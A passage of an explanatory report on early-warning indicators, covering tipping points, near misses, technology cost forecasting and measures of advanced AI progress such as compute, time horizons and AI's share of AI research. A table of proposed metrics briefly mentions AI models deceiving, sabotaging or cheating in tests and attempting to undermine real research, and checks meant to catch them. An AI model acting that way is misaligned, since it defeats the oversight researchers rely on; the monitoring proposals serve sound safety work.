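The effect has appeared in controlled experiments. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* reports that fluctuations in laboratory yeast populations grew larger and lasted longer near the point of collapse. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment on a whole lake, in which researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one pair of lakes, and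 a signal that appears before a shift is complete may still come too late to prevent it.

### Transitions without a warning

The theory applies when changing conditions gradually push a system towards a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, describe three cases it leaves out. A large shock from outside can push a stable system into a new state, as when a sudden increase in fishing destroys a healthy stock. A chance run of ordinary fluctuations can do the same. Conditions can also change so fast that the system passes the tipping point before any trend is visible.

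The signals are not always reliable even when the theory applies. *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators* shows that variance sometimes falls near a transition, for instance when the system becomes less sensitive to a fluctuating environment. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals also tend to appear before thresholds that lead to no catastrophic shift, so false alarms are possible too.

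The statistics also need care, because the result can depend on the length of moving window the analyst chooses. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their variances rise and fall together. Boettiger and Hastings warn that a standard trend test, which assumes independent values, will find a "significant" trend in any large enough data set, whether or not a tipping point is near.

Historical tests are also biased by selecting systems that collapsed, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. Just before collapsing, those populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation far more often than the simulations as a whole.

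This happens because a stable population normally returns towards its usual size. To collapse by chance, it has to take an unusual series of steps in the same direction, which raises both measures. A researcher who looks back at data from famous collapses will therefore find "warnings" even where conditions never changed. These warnings would have been useless at the time, because most populations that drift that far recover.

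The title refers to the mistake in court of treating a match as proof of guilt. Evidence that would rarely match an innocent person can still match several innocent people in a large city. Chance collapses are rare too, but a search through history for collapses will find them. The best protection is an experiment with many copies of the system, including copies that do not collapse. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point. It gave no false warnings in the 266 cases, though they do not claim it is immune to the bias. In a later reply, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they accept that purely chance transitions may never be detectable in advance.

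Stock-market crashes may belong in that category. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined major crashes in three American and two European share indices. Variance rose before the crashes, but they found no critical slowing down. In terms of the model, σ had grown while a had not. They suggest that larger shocks caused the crashes, and caution that rising variance may also give false alarms.

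Epidemics fit the theory better, at least when a disease returns gradually. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average, and travellers occasionally bring in new cases. The expected number of local infections in the next generation is R times the present number, so R corresponds to a. If R is 0.5, one imported case leads to an outbreak of two people on average, including the traveller. At 0.9 the average is ten, and at 1 the disease can sustain itself. A health department might therefore see outbreaks grow larger and last longer as immunity declines and R rises.

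There is no such warning if a new virus arrives with R already well above 1. O'Brien and Clements (2021) tested these signals on daily COVID-19 cases from 24 countries and found that they worked better when a wave followed a period of critical slowing down. A health department can't know beforehand which kind of wave is coming, so the absence of a signal is weak reassurance.

### Near misses and smaller events

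Near misses and small events are much more common than disasters. Suppose a supervisor has records of 40 bank runs that the authorities contained, and an indicator warned of 32 of them. The 95 per cent interval for its hit rate is 64 to 91 per cent, far narrower than the interval from two crises. But this is the hit rate for contained runs, which may differ from the rate for crises that the supervisor wants to know.

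The number of crises equals the number of bank runs multiplied by the share that escalate into crises. An indicator of runs is a good guide to crises only if that share is fairly stable. If runs fall from ten a year to five, but the share that escalate rises from 1 to 4 per cent, the expected number of crises doubles while the indicator improves. This could happen if deposit insurance prevented runs at small banks while the largest banks became more dependent on one another.

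Small events are most informative when the same process produces the large ones. A measles outbreak of three people and an epidemic of thousands both depend on R, the average number of people each patient infects. Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues (2003), in *Measles outbreaks in a population with declining vaccine uptake*, inferred from the growing size of British outbreaks that R was rising towards 1. They did not need data from a past epidemic under the same conditions to detect the danger. In 2008, health officials declared measles endemic in Britain again.

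Minor accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of major ones when the two have different causes. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones, but slips and falls share few causes with explosions. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had taken its improving personal injury record as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

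Changes in reporting can also distort a count of near misses. If an airline promises not to punish pilots who report their mistakes, reports will probably rise even as flying gets safer.

Even an accurate record of near misses is easy to misread, because each one shows both that something went wrong and that the remaining protection held. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in booster rockets on several space shuttle flights before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Engineers debating whether to launch Challenger compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or warmer.

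No space shuttle had been lost before Challenger, but earlier near misses with damaged seals were a strong warning when analysed together with the undamaged flights. They were not enough to estimate the probability of a disaster reliably, because Challenger launched near freezing and no earlier shuttle had flown with its seals colder than about 12°C.

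## Forecasting technology from trends, patents and precursors

People who forecast technology usually want to know when its cost or performance will reach some level, such as the price at which solar power undercuts coal. They can't test that forecast on earlier cases of the same event, because there are none. But solar panels have a price every year, so a forecaster can take each past year in turn, forecast later prices using only the data available at the time, and compare the forecasts with the actual prices. Repeating this for dozens of technologies gives thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. This method, called backtesting, shows how far off trend forecasts usually are, even if no technology has yet reached the level of interest.

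Backtesting a trend doesn't test predictions about what will happen when it reaches a particular level. For example, the falling price of custom-made viral DNA may indicate when almost anyone will be able to afford it, but not whether anyone will misuse it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

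cost in year t = starting cost × e^(−rt)

With r = 0.1, the cost halves about every seven years.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

With w = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. A government that wants cheap solar panels need only wait if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right, it can make costs fall faster by buying panels.

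In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They backtested each law from every possible starting year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined time and cumulative production overfitted, much like the flexible models of banking crises. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

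Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls at a constant rate of about 11 per cent a year, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of a forecast.

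A sudden change in production gives a better comparison. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites research on military goods in the Second World War, when output surged. Growing production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds elsewhere, progress would slow but not stop when production levels off.

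Nagy and colleagues found that errors for all the laws they compared were large even at short horizons and grew at longer ones. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, and the square root of this error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

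### How far a trend can stray

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for such errors. It assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant drift plus a random shock, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises it in every later year. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change in the logarithm over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead from today's cost.

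The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. If each shock has a standard deviation of K, the τ shocks still to come add K²τ to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which adds K²τ²/m. In total:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows one standard deviation as a multiple of the forecast cost when K is 0.1. A factor of 1.56 means the actual cost could easily be 56 per cent above the forecast or 36 per cent below it.

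| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 1.73 |

More data improve a two-year forecast only a little but a 20-year forecast considerably, because error in the estimated drift grows faster than the accumulated shocks as the forecast extends further ahead. Long forecasts of trends with short records are therefore especially uncertain, including extrapolations of the time horizons of AI models.

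For early warning, the date matters more than the cost, and it is harder to predict. If r is 0.1 and a trend based on ten years of data is projected to cross a threshold in ten years, an error of one standard deviation in either direction moves the crossing to about seven years or about 17. The date is not much easier to predict for technologies that improve faster, because K tends to rise with the rate of improvement, as Farmer and Lafond found. If r is 0.5, their results imply a K of about 0.4, and the range is still roughly seven to 15 years.

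Farmer and Lafond backtested the method on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. One likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance raises the ten-year factor in the table from 1.56 to about 1.9. When they allowed for correlation between neighbouring years, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well, but they had chosen the strength of the correlation to produce that match.

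Their data also make the trends look somewhat more dependable than they would have looked to a forecaster at the time. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which to remove. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, and 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals, whose costs probably respond to the same energy prices.

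A forecast with a known error can give the probability of an event that has never happened. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and gets no cheaper, while the price of panels falls by about 10 per cent a year. The trends cross after 11 years. If the rival's price stayed constant, their method would put the chance that panels are cheaper at about 10 per cent after five years, 50 per cent after 11 and just under 80 per cent after 20. A government could set a warning threshold for that probability, as central banks can with a model of banking crises.

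The direction of the errors is less clear. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted at long horizons. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a comparison covering six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than experts or trend models predicted. A standard correction in one direction would therefore be unwise.

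### Patents as an earlier signal

Estimating a trend requires years of measurements, which Singh and colleagues note are rare in large fields such as software and clinical medicine. Patents are available for almost every field, and inventors often file them before a product reaches the market. The team therefore used patents to estimate how fast each technology improves.

Singh and colleagues first sorted American patents into technologies, using the two classification systems that cover them. A patent that both systems place under internal-combustion engines, for example, almost certainly concerns engines. They took every overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other, then discarded those that were very small or no larger than chance would produce. This left 1,757 technologies, which cover 97 per cent of the patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015.

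They then calculated each patent's centrality, which measures how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. They adjusted the measure for the patent's age and field by comparing the real network with randomly rearranged versions, so that scores run from 0 to 1. A technology with high average centrality draws on, and contributes to, many lines of invention. If X is that average, the estimated yearly rate of improvement is roughly

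e^(6.22X − 4.97)

before a statistical correction. An average of 0.4 gives about 8 per cent a year, and 0.7 gives about 54 per cent. The published estimates range from 1.9 per cent for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for software that manages computer networks.

The evidence for the formula comes from 30 technologies whose improvement researchers had measured directly. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee tested several patent measures on them and found that centrality worked best, correlating at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. The correlation is strong, but centrality explains only about 64 per cent of the variation, and the result is probably overstated because centrality was picked as the best of several measures on 30 cases. The technologies with direct measurements cover less than 15 per cent of patents. The highest estimates are for software, where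 there is little to check them against.

An earlier patent indicator performed similarly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that Benson and Magee found that technologies improved faster when their patents were newer, were cited more and drew on more recent knowledge. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), such patent data explained 76 per cent of the variation in improvement rates across 28 technologies. This figure is not directly comparable with that of Triulzi and colleagues, who predicted the logarithm of the rate.

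Patents also give less lead time than they might seem to. Singh and colleagues measured centrality three years after each patent was granted, so that citations could accumulate. They also used the patent office's later reclassification of old patents, which an analyst at the time would not have had. They say the original classes define slightly different technologies, so a test with real-time data would be worthwhile. Even a perfect estimate would give only the speed of improvement, so a forecaster would also need to know a technology's current performance to predict when it will reach a given level.

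### Papers, precursors and signposts

Scientific papers often appear before patents. In 2010 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, announced a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). It funded software to scan papers and patents for technical ideas about to become prominent. Researchers can backtest such software by running it on old papers and checking which ideas later spread. But this test uses papers both to make the forecast and to check it, and wide discussion of an idea in later papers doesn't mean that it works. Papers on high-temperature superconductors multiplied after their discovery in 1986, yet four decades later few power cables use these materials.

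One remedy is to have specialists interpret the counts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, sorts more than 259 million publications into clusters and then discusses the trends with experts. This should filter out some fads, but it makes the method harder to backtest because the experts already know how past trends turned out.

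*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the magazine *MIT Technology Review*'s past predictions of breakthroughs to be poor, and suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to scientific advances. Many new products become affordable because existing components, such as lasers and memory chips, improve rapidly for decades. A forecaster could therefore watch these components for signs of the next product.

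Those components are precursors, technologies whose progress tends to come before that of another. A precursor can show that something is technically possible without showing that anyone will pay for it. Joseph Martino's textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* discusses the classic case of combat aircraft, which for decades reached new speeds before passenger aircraft did. That relationship broke down after fighters passed the speed of sound. Apart from Concorde and its short-lived Soviet rival, airliners stayed below that speed because supersonic flight was noisy and expensive.

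When there is no trend to follow, forecasters can work backwards from an imagined future. New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026) describes a proposal from the US National Research Council for doing this. Forecasters write an account of a possible future, work out which developments would have to come first, arrange them in a roadmap and watch for signs of each. For commercial fusion power, the signs might include a reactor that runs for weeks and a first contract to sell its electricity. Intelligence analysts similarly list the steps that would come before an attack.

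The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warned against relying exclusively on historical data, a view that favours signposts over trends. But this approach had almost no track record. When the National Academies examined X2, a continuous forecasting system commissioned in 2007, it had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. Forecasters can test signposts if they attach dates to them. New Space Economy suggests that a forecast for 2040 should name the signs expected by 2028, 2032 and 2036, so that people can revise the forecast if those signs fail to appear.

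### How accurate expert forecasts have been

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate overall, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, which suggests that they are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

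A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. The 38 per cent rate is not as poor as it sounds, because with the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond observed, a ten-year trend forecast for a technology that improves by 10 per cent a year would succeed only about 40 per cent of the time.

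The 14 per cent is worse than it looks, because the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. The window is 12 years for a 20-year forecast and about seven months for a one-year forecast.

Researchers have to decide what a forecast meant before they can score it. The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, extended this work for the Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy, its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and kept the 2,092 that were specific and complete enough to assess. A forecast as vague as "robotics will become more important" would have been excluded rather than counted as wrong. The analysts were able to check 1,055 of the remaining forecasts against later evidence, so the accuracy figures cover fewer than half of the original set.

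Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 predictions for about 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s or 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensors, computing and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar divide among 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967. Fewer than half were good and timely overall, but Kott and Perconti put the figure for computing and communications at about 80 per cent.

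Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14 per cent comes from how the forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and reworded others. If an author had written that a technology might arrive given enough progress, they removed the condition and treated the statement as a firm prediction. This could count against a careful author, but other choices helped the forecasters. A technology counted if any advanced country had built and tested a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020, however early that happened. Experts also gave partial credit to about one statement in eight.

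They also use a looser measure, under which 89 per cent of the predictions pointed to a promising direction for research. That may reassure research funders, but a direction can stay promising for decades without producing a weapon.

The 0.76 resembles the precision of an alarm system, the share of its alarms that were right. It is not a hit rate, because Kott and Perconti did not count the important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted. They acknowledge this as a serious limitation, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never arrived. Measuring the hit rate would require listing the major military technologies of 2020 first and then searching the old forecasts for them.

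The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* proposes a different standard, under which a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard is sensible, and an inaccurate forecast could meet it by prompting useful preparations. But it is even harder to apply, because nobody can observe the decisions people would otherwise have made.

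### When an industry adopts the trend as a target

Moore's law is the most famous successful technology forecast, but the chip industry also worked to make it come true. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published shared roadmaps of what chips should achieve over the following 15 years, and companies in Europe and Asia later joined them. Equipment makers knew when the next generation of machines had to be ready, and chipmakers expected to lose customers if they fell behind.

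Keeping to the schedule became steadily more expensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The smooth line therefore reflected growing effort as well as the technology. A forecaster who watched only the line would have had no warning if companies had decided the next doubling was not worth the money.

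A target can also change what people measure. Chipmakers once named each generation of chips after a physical dimension of its transistors. The numbers in the names kept falling on schedule after the dimensions stopped keeping pace, so an analyst who extrapolated the names would have seen no slowdown. The transistor gates on a "3-nanometre" chip are several times longer than 3 nanometres.

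## What can be tracked on the way to advanced AI

People who want early warning of advanced AI could track many things. Expert surveys give predicted dates but don't show what would change the experts' minds, and projects that measure AI progress collect dozens of figures without ranking them by importance. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose what to track. Like some other forecasters, they work backwards from a future event to identify what would have to happen first. They call these warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

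### Expert maps of milestones

Once someone has chosen the event, the method has three steps.

1. Experts name milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists can name human abilities that machines lack. Each limit then becomes a milestone.
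2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate maps and merge them in discussion, with a vote where they can't agree.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are single milestones that block the way to an important later one. These are the canaries.

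In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for early-warning indicators of high-level machine intelligence. They defined it as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require, a lower bar than the "every task" definition in the surveys of AI researchers. Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. Among other things, they asked what deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, such as grammar and causal reasoning.

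One of the milestones was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and update knowledge. On the map, one arrow leads into it, from compact representations, because a system cannot store every detail of what it perceives. Five arrows lead out, to abilities that depend on flexible memory. A system has to retrieve and change old information to reinterpret it, to learn from changing data and to keep learning over time. It also needs memories of past actions to plan when rewards come long afterwards, and memories of earlier observations to draw analogies. Flexible memory became a canary because so many milestones depend on it. So did abstract, symbol-like representations, which Cremer and Whittlestone expected to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. The 2021 paper added a third canary, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

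The results are only an illustration, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and present the map as one of many possible. The same interviews led to two canaries in 2020 and three in 2021, so the list depends on where the arrows go and how many a milestone needs to count as a canary. It also depends on how finely the map divides the milestones. Some of the 34 may be different names for the same problem, and splitting one milestone into two adds an arrow to everything that leads to it.

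A canary also has to be observable before the milestones that depend on it. AI models now write grammatical prose and solve very hard mathematical problems, two abilities that the map places after symbol-like representations. The map would not have given a usable warning of these abilities, because either the models developed such representations without anyone recording when, or the map was wrong that the abilities depend on them.

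A narrower event, such as the manipulation of voters, may be easier to map. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. If they answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts could map the steps towards more convincing bots. They might choose sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion in text, as a canary.

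Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms, since missing an important milestone is worse than monitoring an unimportant one. They also acknowledge that progress after a canary (an early-warning milestone) could be too fast for anyone to prepare, and that a good map of the milestones might help developers build the technology sooner. Someone would have to record the method's forecasts and compare them with later progress to find out how accurate it is.

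Most of the indicators that researchers follow are not based on such a map, but they fall into a rough causal order. Companies buy chips and use them to train more capable models. They then use the models in their own research, which may speed up the next round of development, while other firms adopt the models.

### Computing power and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. An outsider can estimate it as

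chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of full speed achieved

A training run on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The inputs to this calculation are hard to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute they used for pre-training, the main stage of training. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs in early 2026 at between $100 million and $1 billion. They also cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

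Chip sales and construction are easier to observe. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to 26 July (Fortune, August 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, September 2026). Tom's Hardware added up the 2026 investment plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon after their first-quarter results and got $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, July 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*).

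These figures should rise before larger training runs, which should come before more capable models. Spending plans probably give the longest lead time, because a company has to build a data centre before it can train models there. But they are also the least direct sign of more capable models, because the same chips are used to run existing models for customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. A rise in spending may therefore reflect demand for existing AI more than preparation for more advanced systems.

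### Capability

The best-known capability indicator is the time horizon, from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

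METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, people do the tasks to establish how long each one takes, and each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If t is that length and h the 50 per cent horizon, the curve can be written as

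chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is only one hour. Someone who needs reliable work should look at the 80 per cent figure, which Chan and colleagues gave as 1 hour 10 minutes for the most advanced model when they wrote.

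*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and did not regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, so the latest firm reading is the lower bound from May.

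Time horizons should rise before AI can complete long projects without help. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The statistical model behind it gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

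expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The scale has no natural unit, so only differences between scores mean anything. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, puts that model at 167. The last two scores imply a rise of about 16 points a year.

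Hard benchmarks are meant to show whether models can solve problems unlike those in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing companies.

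*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and that Astra later reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of problems. Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can give no further warning because better models cannot score higher.

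### AI's share of AI research

If AI takes over much of the work of developing AI, progress could speed up quickly. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 metrics for AI companies. Some track how much of the work AI does, and others track the pace of progress or whether people can still check the results.

| Metric | What it records | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to test | Companies and outside testers |
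| Human–AI comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies and research organisations |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's checks catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Companies |
| Misalignment evaluations | How far models tend to deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | Companies and outside testers |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Companies; outsiders from existing results |
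| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies, to governments in confidence |
| Researcher time allocation | Time spent on research tasks and on directing or checking AI | Companies, with software that outsiders build |
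| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, and when someone found them | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI's attempts to undermine real research | Companies, to governments in confidence |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outsiders from public sources |
| Compute distribution | Split of compute between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies, to governments in confidence; outsiders from public sources |
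| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Companies, to governments in confidence |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Companies |

Software would measure how researchers allocate their time by sorting their screen activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. A shift from writing code to checking AI's code would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and the figures could also change because the company has new priorities.

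The capital share needs only the company's accounts:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $600 million on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other research costs. Its capital share is 60 per cent. If it replaces $100 million worth of staff with AI that costs as much to run, the share rises to 70 per cent. But the share would also reach 70 per cent if the company kept all its staff and spent another $333 million on training. The distribution of compute would help tell these cases apart, because only the first involves more internal use of AI.

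Companies hold most of the data and have reasons to keep them private. Their spending on compute could reveal their strategy to rivals, and Chan and colleagues suggest that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount and compute use, but they can't see how a company makes decisions.

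Chan and colleagues describe many of the metrics as lagging indicators of automation. Evaluations of AI on research tasks may give earlier warning, although real automation is hard to predict from them. But even the lagging metrics could rise before AI progress accelerates sharply.

That acceleration may not be proportional to the share of work that AI does. Suppose AI reduces 90 days of a 100-day project to almost nothing. The project then takes about ten days, so it is ten times as fast. If AI does the same to nine of the remaining ten days, the project becomes 100 times as fast as it was originally, although the automated share has risen only from 90 to 99 per cent. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck, such as choosing the direction of research, could therefore barely change the metrics.

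Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a regular measurement. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) puts the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company notes, so the level needs independent confirmation. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. That much higher figure measures something less demanding, because a model can write code to a researcher's instructions without leading the work.

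OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports progress as a milestone. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Adoption, employment and incidents

Adoption should rise before AI has large effects on the economy. The US Census Bureau surveys firms about whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or uses a chatbot to write a few letters, so the figure is a poor measure of how extensively firms use AI.

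*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of surveyed firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

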